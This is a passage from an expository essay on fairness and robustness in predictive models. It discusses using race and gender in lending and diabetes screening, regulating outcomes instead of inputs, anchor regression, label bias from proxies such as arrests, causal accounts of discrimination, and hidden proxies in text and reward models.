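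Letting a lender see race can even help the group that a ban on using race is meant to protect. In Gillis's example, the lender knows who went to college, and ability is equally common in every group, but colleges discriminate. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In each, half the people have high ability and default at a rate of 5 percent, while the other half default at 15 percent. Everyone with high ability in the majority went to college, but only half of the high-ability people in the minority did, and nobody with low ability went.

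A lender that can't see race estimates a risk of 13 percent for every applicant without a college education. If it breaks even at 12 percent, it refuses them all. A lender that can see race estimates a risk of 11.7 percent for minority applicants without a college education, because a third of them have high ability, and it lends to them. The average predicted risk is 11 percent for the minority and 9 percent for the majority if the lender can't see race, and 10 percent for both if it can.

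Gillis concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will reduce disparities. She cites Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) among a growing number of scholars who doubt that wholesale exclusion of protected characteristics is useful. She also warns that restricting lenders to a list of approved, traditional inputs would keep some people out of the credit market. In 2010, about 11 percent of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 percent had one too thin or too old to score. Records of rent or utility payments could show that some of them are good risks.

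### Real loans and the effect of adding race and gender

Using race to price real loans could hurt the minority group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using a model that did not include race or gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, it should earn about the same return on loans to every group. The platform earned 7.7 percent a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3 percent on loans to men and 9.1 percent on loans to women. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively cheap loans for the risk they posed.

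The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the lender's variables. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors and would have changed the lender's decisions as follows.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
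| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

These are estimates, partly because the platform had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Lenders can't legally make the change, because American law prohibits using race or gender in these decisions.

Using race and gender raised the overall AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so banning them barely reduced this lender's ability to rank applicants. The ban mainly shifted outcomes between groups, helping Black applicants and hurting women. A person who supports the ban for the sake of both groups would have to accept that it hurt one of them.

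### Diabetes screening with and without race

In medicine, the argument for using race is easier to make because patients in every group can gain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained models to estimate the risk of diabetes for 18,000 people in a national health survey. They relied on earlier research, which found that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. Below that level, drawbacks such as time off work outweigh the benefit.

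A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a risk of about 1.15 percent for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but nearly 2 percent of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes, so this patient would miss a worthwhile test. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9 percent when the true rate was 1.3 percent, which would lead to a needless test.

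Leaving out race and ethnicity meant that nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from, while about 9 percent of white patients would receive screening whose expected drawbacks outweighed its benefits. A model that included race avoided these systematic errors. However, the percentages don't measure how serious each error is. Near the 1.5 percent threshold, the benefits and drawbacks of a test almost cancel out, so a wrong decision there does a patient little harm.

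Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also take seriously the moral objection that race-based estimates may encourage people to believe in inherent differences between races and may add to the distrust that many minority patients already feel towards American health care. A count of correct screening decisions would not include these harms, and the researchers accept that the harms might outweigh the benefits.

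### Regulating outcomes instead of inputs

Opponents of restriction do not want to leave lenders and hospitals unsupervised. Gillis proposes a test in three stages:

1. The lender builds its model with whatever inputs and method it likes.
2. A regulator applies the finished pricing rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers.
3. The regulator compares the prices across groups and decides whether the differences amount to discrimination.

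The test is possible because an automated lender has a complete pricing rule before anyone applies for a loan. At the third stage, the regulator could ask whether the new model produces larger disparities than traditional pricing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published such a comparison in 2019, which the algorithmic lender Upstart had run on its own model.

The regulator could also ask whether similar borrowers in different groups pay the same price. But it would then need to list the characteristics that make borrowers similar, which amounts to listing the legitimate reasons for charging them different prices. Gillis acknowledges that this is a moral choice. This test is still less restrictive than limiting inputs, because a lender could use something that isn't on the list, such as rent payments, as long as it didn't create significant disparities between borrowers who are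 alike on the listed characteristics.

Coots and colleagues recommend comparing profits, which requires only the payments on each loan and the borrowers' demographics. Comparing default rates is less reliable. If a lender approves everyone with a risk below 10 percent, a group with more members just under the limit will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to all. But the profit test would miss a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly.

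A badly chosen outcome target can do as much harm as a ban on inputs. In the diabetes data, 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients were above the threshold for screening. To screen 85 percent of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with risks as low as about 1 percent and refuse Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5 percent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore prefer to check *calibration*, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Calibration does not, however, protect against bias in the recorded outcome.

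When money is limited, they would ask the people affected how to make the trade-off. They simulated a city that offers free rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse and their rides therefore cost more. The policy that got the most people to court added 730 appearances and gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides would still have added 710. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19 percent chose the policy with the most appearances, so a designer who aimed only to maximize appearances would have gone against the preferences of most respondents.

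Decision thresholds deserve the same scrutiny. Narayanan quotes *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a bail study in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three others simulated replacing judges' forecasts with an algorithm's. In the simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no change in jailing, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime, and racial disparities would shrink. But these figures don't establish how risky a defendant must be before detention is justified. Stevenson and Mayson, whose 2022 paper Narayanan also describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. Judging by outcomes can therefore lead to ending forecast-based detention altogether, which is stricter than any ban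 on inputs.

American law remains an obstacle to this approach. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* objects that judging a model only by its accuracy conflicts with long-standing discrimination law. It proposes an Input Accountability Test. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts the target and a remainder, and excludes the input if the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic. Gillis replies that even ordinary credit variables might fail the test, which could end individual pricing.

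Outcome regulation also needs a regulator willing to enforce it. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) documents how American lenders worked to reduce discrimination just before the current administration began dismantling the rules that had prompted this work. A lender can obey a ban on an input without supervision, but an outcome test only protects people if someone keeps running it and acts on the results.

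## Partial restriction: how far to discount an unstable or biased feature

A designer who distrusts a feature can also keep it but limit how much the model relies on it. In intensive care, patients on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, die more often than others because doctors give these drugs to the most severely ill. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) expect the drugs' effect on blood pressure to be stable but their link with death to shift with treatment policy. Ignoring the drugs deprives a model of a good sign of how ill a patient is, but relying on them fully may lead it to overestimate the risk of death in a hospital that prescribes them more freely.

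### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* turns the amount of discounting into a number that the designer sets. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from a recorded variable that produces differences within the training data, such as the hospital or the year. They call it the *anchor*, and none of the other variables may influence it. The method divides each prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. If the anchor is the hospital, the first part is simply the average error at that hospital. The method then chooses the coefficients b that minimize

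$$E\big[((I-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big]$$

where P_A picks out the part of the error that the anchor A predicts, and I − P_A leaves the remainder.

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, it ignores differences between hospitals and fits only the variation within them. As γ goes to infinity, the method requires that the anchor not predict any of the error. This gives the causal coefficient if the anchor affects the outcome only through the features.

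Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden confounder H and an anchor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$X=A+H+N_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+N_Y$$

H and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but the confounding makes a higher coefficient better for prediction. For any γ, the fitted coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table gives the model's mean squared error on data where a fixed shift in X replaces the anchor.

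| γ | Coefficient | Error with no shift | Error with a shift of 2.24 | Error with a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Infinity (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Of these four settings, the causal one is best only for shifts larger than about 3.5, and the shifts in the training data were of size 1. A designer who expects shifts between those sizes does better with γ = 5.

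For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity being minimized equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as far. Setting γ = 5 therefore minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, times as large as those the anchor produced in training. The minimax result for causal models covers interventions of any strength, whereas here the designer can choose how large a shift to protect against and give up only as much accuracy as that protection requires.

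The causal result assumed that the anchor does not act directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder. If it does, the causal coefficient can't be recovered, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved anything. If H shifts by t in the example above, the error of the causal coefficient rises by 4t² and that of ordinary regression by only 1.78t², so the causal model, which was meant to be the safest, is the worst of the four.

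### Anchor regression in nine intensive care databases

Londschien and colleagues applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine databases in Europe, the United States and China, with the database as the anchor. They also built a version based on decision trees, for which the guarantee is unproven. The models predicted outcomes such as a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The researchers tested each model on a database left out of its training.

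For creatinine, the tree version with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1 percent on four of the databases and by about 3 percent on the one from a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine. To judge whether such gains matter, the researchers estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. In several databases the best γ roughly doubled that number, so even a small percentage gain can be worth having. The improvement varied across databases and tasks.

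Choosing γ was difficult. The usual approach is to leave out each training database in turn and pick the value that performs best on average. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most dissimilar hospitals, where discounting could help most. The designer has to guess how different the next hospital will be, and data from similar hospitals are little help in estimating that.

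A hospital needs outside data less as its own records grow. For five of the databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Using the outside model unchanged worked best when there were very few local patients, and refitting it on the local data worked best when there were more. The case for discounting unstable features is therefore strongest for a hospital that has just opened or has kept poor records.

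### A stable core, with the rest relearned on site

Refitting needs local outcomes, which a hospital may not learn for months. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show that a model can sometimes relearn its unstable features without them. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model on stable features only, using a method such as IRM, and calibrate its probabilities.
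2. In the new environment, let this model assign provisional labels to cases whose true outcome nobody knows.
3. Train a second model to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
4. Correct the second model for the mistakes in the provisional labels.
5. Combine the two models' predictions.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid X_U)=\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid X_U)+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}$$

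where X_U stands for the unstable features, Ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of provisional labels that are right in each class. The stable model's own probabilities are enough to estimate these shares.

In Colored MNIST, shape is right 75 percent of the time and the meaning of colour changes between environments. Suppose the shape model labels 70 percent of the green images in a new environment as high digits. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1), so 90 percent of green images are high digits. Labelling every green image a high digit would therefore be wrong 10 percent of the time, even though the shape labels used to calculate this are wrong 25 percent of the time. If both classes are equally common, the odds from shape and colour can be multiplied, so a green image whose shape suggests a high digit has odds of 3 × 9, or 27 to 1, of being one.

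In their test with reversed colours, accuracy was 27.9 percent with ordinary training, 70.6 percent with the stable model alone and 88.1 percent with the adapted model. A model trained on true labels from the test environment reached 89.9 percent. The researchers chose some settings by looking at test performance. They also suggest using the method for features missing from the training data. For example, a diabetes model based on age and genetics could learn from unlabelled records to use glucose levels, which are an effect of the disease.

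The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Among images of high digits, for example, the ones with misleading shapes must be as likely to be green as the others. Without this condition, the problem may have no solution. Suppose two test results are each positive in half of all patients, independently of each other. In one hospital, patients have the disease only if both tests are positive. In another, they have it only if the first is positive and the second negative. A positive second test therefore makes the disease more likely in one hospital and rules it out in the other. But unlabelled records from the two hospitals look identical, and the first test predicts the disease equally well in both, so neither the records nor the first test can be used to work out how to interpret the second.

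In that case the method would ignore the second test and use only the first, which does no harm. It is more dangerous if an "unstable" feature is really a copy of the stable one, because the copy predicts the provisional labels perfectly. The formula then gives a probability of 1.5, which the method cuts to 1, and the combined model assigns 100% probability to answers that are wrong a quarter of the time.

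The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In one simulation, Eastwood and colleagues violated it by letting the stable feature influence the unstable one, and adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9 to 88.6 percent. They offer possible explanations but have not identified a weaker sufficient condition. On real images of tissue from an unseen hospital, adaptation made almost no difference. Ordinary training and IRM both reached 90.2 percent accuracy, and the adapted model reached 90.3 percent.

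There may also be no stable set of features to start from. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated environments that differed in a hidden confounder. The outcome rose with the feature within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope, and methods such as IRM made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average there, recovered the right direction. Adding a feature that stands in for the hidden confounder, which a causes-only rule would exclude, improved predictions further.

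### Keeping a feature only as context

A model needs some unstable features to interpret the others. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it. A model trained on this study's data will treat age as a sign of disease. Deleting age would not fix this, because brain scans and memory scores also vary with age. Zhu and colleagues instead subtract the evidence for disease that age provides only because of how the study enrolled people, and they interpret the scan relative to the patient's age.

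In their simplest illustration, disease S and background B are each +1 or −1, and a measurement equals S + B plus a little noise. If enrolment makes S and B agree in 90 percent of cases, guessing the disease from the background is wrong 10 percent of the time, but this rises to 90 percent in a study where the pattern is reversed. Subtracting B from the measurement and taking the sign is wrong about 2 percent of the time in both studies. In experiments they call exploratory, they predicted deaths across two intensive care databases, and their full method raised the AUC over ordinary training by 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other.

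### Dropping a feature because the label is biased

All these methods assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Often it is a proxy: courts care about crime but record arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a rule for this situation. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy on which the model is trained, Z the doubtful feature and X the other features. Drop Z if

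$$\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]\big)=-\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]\big)$$

Among people who are alike on the other features, Z may go up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. If so, and if the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z is certain to reduce the error on the true outcome.

Their main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. In the example, where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit, but heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same behaviour. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, since it took fewer to build up the same record, and will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on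 arrests will raise their risk score even though they are less of a risk.

The equations from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues can be used to quantify this. In one example, every variable has a variance of 1, policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. Given past arrests, the neighbourhood's covariance is then +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future crime.

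| Model trained on arrests | Mean squared error on future arrests | Mean squared error on future crime |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The model with more information is a worse forecast of crime than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1. But it would look like the better of the two on the records available to its developers.

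The neighbourhood is still informative here. A model trained on actual crime would use it to lower the scores of people from heavily policed areas, and would have an error of 0.97. Exclusion is a second-best remedy for developers who can't observe crime. The sign rule is also cautious about excluding features, because in the linear case a feature already does harm when its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy. If living in a heavily policed area were associated with somewhat more crime, the signs could agree even though the model without neighbourhood was still more accurate.

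This argument for exclusion rests on accuracy alone, so even a person who cares nothing for fairness has reason to accept it. It is consistent with the general argument for more information, which assumes that the decision-maker knows the correct probabilities for the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra features help as usual. The accuracy argument would give no reason to exclude neighbourhood if it did predict crime, but Jorgensen's objection, that people should be able to avoid what counts against them, would still apply.

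The rule also applies to the pneumonia model, which predicted death under existing care as a proxy for the risk of death without intensive care. In the records, patients with asthma died less often than other patients, but they would die more often than others if both groups were sent home. A team that can't change the target should therefore drop asthma as a feature.

Nobody can compute the sign for the true outcome from records that contain only the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 real felony cases from one American county and simulated future crime under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worse when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

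The researchers could check this in health care, where hospitals had used predicted medical costs to select patients for extra care, although costs understate the needs of people with poor access to doctors. A model restricted to 128 features describing current health found more patients with serious needs, and selected more Black patients, than a model with 150 features that included past costs and demographics. The test used a synthetic version of the real records, and both results held at every programme size tested.

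### What each rule needs to know in advance

| Rule | What the designer must know or assume | Data needed from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | A recorded source of past shifts, and how much larger future shifts in the same directions could be | None |
| Stable core with adaptation | Which features are stable, and that the others are independent of them given the outcome | Unlabelled cases |
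| Feature kept as context | That cohorts differ in whom they enrol but not in how the disease works | None to remove the enrolment effect, if the new shift resembles earlier ones |
| Exclusion for biased labels | Whether the feature goes up or down with the true outcome, given the other features | None, but a small sample of true outcomes would help greatly |

Anchor regression requires the least causal knowledge, since no one has to sort features into good and bad, but it can't detect a biased label. If police in every city make more arrests where they patrol more, neighbourhood will predict arrests equally well everywhere. Anchor regression with the city as the anchor would then have no basis for discounting neighbourhood, and a designer looking for stable features might even put it in the core. The hospital marker on an X-ray is the opposite case, because the diagnosis may be recorded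 correctly while the marker's link to it changes from place to place. Developers who train on a proxy and plan to use the model elsewhere should therefore examine the label first, since a method that stabilises predictions of arrests will also stabilise their bias.

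## Can the legitimate grounds be specified?

A team that wants to limit a model to legitimate grounds has to specify which features are legitimate, or at least give a rule for identifying them. Some features are easy to classify. For example, age influences the risk of dying of pneumonia, while a metal token on an X-ray does not. Most features in real datasets are harder to classify.

### Features that are both cause and effect

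Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the features for 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, income and voting. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. In the task of predicting whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, only four of the 25 features counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past.

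Exercise did not count as clearly causal. It lowers the risk of diabetes, but people who learn they have diabetes also have a reason to exercise more, since it helps control their blood sugar. Body weight raises the same problem, because obesity makes diabetes more likely and insulin treatment can add weight. Nastl and Hardt put such features in a broader "arguably causal" class of 17, which included the original four. In two tasks based on intensive care records, five of 7,491 features were clearly causal and 1,445 were arguably causal. A "causes only" rule could therefore produce very different models, depending on how much doubt the designer tolerates.

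Dates would settle some of these cases. Exercise in the years before a diagnosis can hardly be a response to it, but a survey of present habits doesn't record past exercise. Other cases would stay open, such as health insurance. Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect of diabetes because the cost of treatment gives people a reason to get cover. But the outcome in this task is a diagnosis, and insured people may get one more often because they see doctors more.

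The best way to handle such disagreements is to test whether they change the conclusions. Nastl and Hardt removed features from the narrow list and added features to the broad one, one at a time, and their conclusions about prediction hardly changed. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives tools for calculating how unfair a supposedly fair model could become if its causal graph omits hidden confounders of limited strength. A designer can then see whether the model would still be judged fair if the graph were modestly wrong. Someone still has to set the limit on the confounders' strength, and a check on overall results doesn't settle whether it was legitimate to deny a particular person a loan because of one disputed feature.

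### Whether race and sex can be causes

Counterfactual fairness compares the score of Ada, the invented job applicant, with the score she would have received as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such comparisons rest on a mistake about what sex is.

Causal graphs assume *modularity*, which means that an analyst can change one variable or arrow without changing the others. In the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. The analyst can therefore imagine men and women applying to mathematics in equal numbers while sex keeps its present meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex with Catholicism. Sunday Mass is one of the practices that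 make up the religion, not a cause or an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

They give the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because hardly anything else in society depends on a person's earlobes. Wider social patterns make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, so a graph that removes them to isolate the "direct effect" of sex also removes the reason for caring about that effect.

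Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experiments on discrimination don't need to change anyone's race. In a 2004 study, researchers sent employers fictional résumés with names that sounded either Black or white, and the résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls for interviews. The researchers changed only a signal of race. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. A dealer can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see how far the offers fall. The test works even though the value of authenticity is socially created.

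*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and explains how race itself could be the cause. It treats race as a summary of more detailed attributes, in the way that red is a summary of crimson and scarlet. A bird that has learned to peck at red objects pecks because they are red, although nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Red counts as the cause as long as every way of changing red to blue has the same effect on the bird. To show that race is a cause in this sense, a researcher has to state which attributes make up a person's race. If a degree from a historically Black university is one of them, changing the name on a résumé but not the university changes only part of the applicant's race.

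Both replies succeed, I think it is fair to say, only by handing the hard question back to people.

 

Weinberger gives the example of an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. The man lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman married to a man, but not if we compare him with a woman married to a woman. No fact about him determines which comparison is right. Among the critics, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* makes a similar demand. It accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every such test needs a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is fair.

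The dispute matters most to designers who adopt counterfactual fairness, which requires them to imagine a whole alternative career for Ada. It matters much less for a rule about her first name, because anyone can change the name on an application. For this reason, Kilbertus recommends intervening on proxies instead of on race or sex.

### Legitimacy depends on the purpose

A feature that is a legitimate ground for one decision may not be for another, as with postcodes in flood insurance and in university admission. A fixed list of approved features would therefore need a new version for every use. Sargeant and Magnusson propose a general rule in its place, which ties legitimacy to the true process that generates the outcome. Let T stand for all the features in that process. Hair length is not a legitimate ground for refusing a loan if

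$$P(\text{default}\mid T,\ \text{hair length})=P(\text{default}\mid T)$$

Hair length may predict default in a lender's records because it reveals gender, but it would add nothing for a lender who knew T.

They apply the rule to a Finnish case. A bank refused a man credit for online purchases because of a score based on his gender, first language, age and place of residence. The bank awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, and it never asked about his income. Finland's discrimination tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but said the bank should have looked at factors such as income, debts, assets and employment. It rejected place of residence because the bank had no evidence that average figures for a district showed anything about one resident's ability to repay. It also rejected age, but said age might be relevant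 for young people with little credit history. So whether a ground is legitimate can vary even between applicants for the same kind of loan.

Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody ever observes the true process. They point out that courts routinely reason about hypothetical alternatives, and the Finnish case shows that a tribunal that doesn't know T can still usefully ask the bank for evidence.

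A more serious difficulty is that the equation also rules out postcodes in flood insurance. An insurer who knew a house's exact height above the river and its history of flooding would learn nothing more from the postcode. Sargeant and Magnusson still accept the postcode in flood insurance as a legitimate proxy for those facts, but they don't accept it in admissions. This is sensible, but someone has to judge what a proxy stands for, because the equation doesn't determine that. Symptoms pose the opposite problem. Fever isn't part of the process that produces pneumonia, yet it would improve a diagnosis even for a doctor who knew every cause, because the causes leave some uncertainty about who falls ill.

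The true process can't determine which grounds are admissible either. The Finnish bank gave women higher scores than men, and the man would have got his credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal excluded gender because the law prohibits its use. Sargeant and Magnusson describe this as the view that gender should not be part of the true process, but a legal ban can't change what leads people to default. It is clearer to ask separately whether a variable is relevant and whether its use is permitted, which is how they say the tribunal examined each one.

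### The proxies that remain

Suppose a team has agreed to exclude gender. Deleting it from the data leaves everything that correlates with it. Imagine two groups of equal size and a number of yes-or-no features, each of which matches a person's group 60 percent of the time, independently of the others among people in the same group. One such feature is not much better than a coin toss. But a majority vote among n of them, where n is odd, identifies the group with probability

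$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

which is 73 percent for nine features and about 92 percent for 49. Dropping two of the nine would lower the figure only to 71 percent. A designer who checked the features one at a time and removed any that matched the group more than 65 percent of the time would keep all 49.

Real features overlap, so 49 of them will often reveal less than this. But features can also reveal more together than any of them does alone. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, suggest an example with pets and salaries. Suppose half the men and half the women own a pet, and half of each group is well paid. Among men, only the well paid own pets, while among women pet ownership is unrelated to pay. Neither feature alone reveals anything about gender, but a well-paid applicant without a pet must be a woman. *Unlawful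 Proxy Discrimination* has a simpler example, a school that used to admit only boys. Many women have now attended it, but every former pupil above a certain age is a man.

A designer who removed every feature that could help to reveal a protected group would have almost no features left. The natural alternative is to allow such proxies in the data but forbid their use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* illustrates this distinction with photographs of faces. A modern program can probably detect skin colour in them, but a system that processes them doesn't necessarily use that information against anyone.

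The law is clear only about nearly perfect proxies. British courts treat a criterion as direct discrimination if everyone it disadvantages belongs to the protected group. For example, one council let people of pensionable age use its swimming pool for free. Pensionable age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the policy disadvantaged only men. A proxy that is right 92 percent of the time would not meet this standard. The European Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible but has set no clear threshold. Weaker proxies fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, under which a decision-maker can offer a justification.

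### A definition that a regulator could apply

Chockler and Halpern describe what a regulator would have to do to certify a bank's loan software. The regulator lists the sensitive variables, such as gender and religion. The bank can ask for others, such as salary, to count as *allowed*, which makes them much like resolving variables. The software is fair if, for every possible applicant, changing the sensitive variables doesn't change the decision as long as the allowed variables keep their actual values.

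The definition is precise, but the choice of allowed variables can have surprising effects. In one example, a bank approves anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity. In the bank's model, all women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all men have high salaries and high impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so the software is fair. Now suppose the regulator makes salary an allowed variable. To test the software on a woman, the regulator must keep her salary low and switch her gender to male. Her impulsivity becomes high, the software rejects her, and the bank fails the test, although it still lends to everyone. A regulator therefore can't decide which variables to allow by considering them one at a time.

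Chockler and Halpern also prove that deciding whether software is fair in this sense is *co-NP-complete*. A single applicant whose result changes with gender proves the software unfair, but proving it fair means ruling out every such applicant, and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants. In their proof, they take any logical formula and describe a bank that approves all men but only those women whose features make the formula true. This bank is fair exactly when every combination of features makes the formula true. A fast general test of fairness could therefore also check whether any formula is always true, and nobody knows how to check that quickly in every case.

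Chockler and Halpern think the problem is manageable in practice because a regulator cares about the people who actually apply, and only needs to run the software once per applicant for every combination of values of the sensitive variables. With 100,000 applicants and 20 combinations, that is two million runs, which is easy for a computer. The argument is convincing about computing time, but the result covers only the applicants in the sample, so Chockler and Halpern want the regulator to repeat the check as new applications arrive.

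Proxies need a separate check. If the software infers from social media which religious holidays a person celebrates, switching the entry for religion will not change the holidays, so the software will pass the test. Chockler and Halpern therefore require that the inputs the regulator has not allowed add almost no information about the sensitive variables to what the allowed inputs reveal. Because the number of subsets of inputs is enormous, they suggest that the regulator train its own program to look for such information, though they concede that the bank may have a better one. The regulator must also watch how the bank prepares its inputs. A bank allowed to use salaries could hide gender in the last digit by recording 87,325 as 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman.

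### Text and images have no columns

Such checks require data with named variables. A photograph consists of pixels and a letter consists of words, so someone has to decide what counts as religion in either before it can be excluded. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the hypothetical example of hiring software that judges qualifications by the vocabulary of an application letter. If education enlarges people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious, the software will tend to mark down religious applicants, although none of them mentions a faith. The words alone don't settle whether their vocabulary is a sign of religion or of education, so a person has to decide.

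The same difficulty affects *reward models*, the models trained on human preferences that score another model's outputs during training. Developers may want a reward model to ignore length so that it doesn't favour padded answers. But a long answer may be long because it contains more substance. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its substance S and its padding P, which vary independently and by the same amount, and only substance makes an answer better. A developer who starts from a perfect score, S, and removes everything that correlates with length is left with

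$$S-\tfrac12(S+P)=\tfrac12(S-P)$$

An answer with one more unit of substance now gains only half a point. If it also has one more unit of padding, it gains nothing, even though it is the better answer. Padding was the feature to exclude, but the data has no column for it. The right definition of padding again depends on the purpose, because a beginner may need an explanation that an expert finds padded.

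Developers can give examples instead of a definition. They could write pairs of answers that differ only in padding and train the reward model to give both the same score. This is an improvement because people often agree about examples more easily than about definitions. But whoever writes the pairs still decides what padding is, and the reward model may treat different things as padding in answers unlike the examples.

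### Choosing environments instead of features

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires less knowledge from the designer, who supplies environments and uses the method to find features that are stable across them. A hospital group, for example, may know that its sites differ in ways unrelated to disease without being able to list those ways. The designer still has to decide which differences a legitimate ground should remain stable across, and that decision can determine which features the method keeps.

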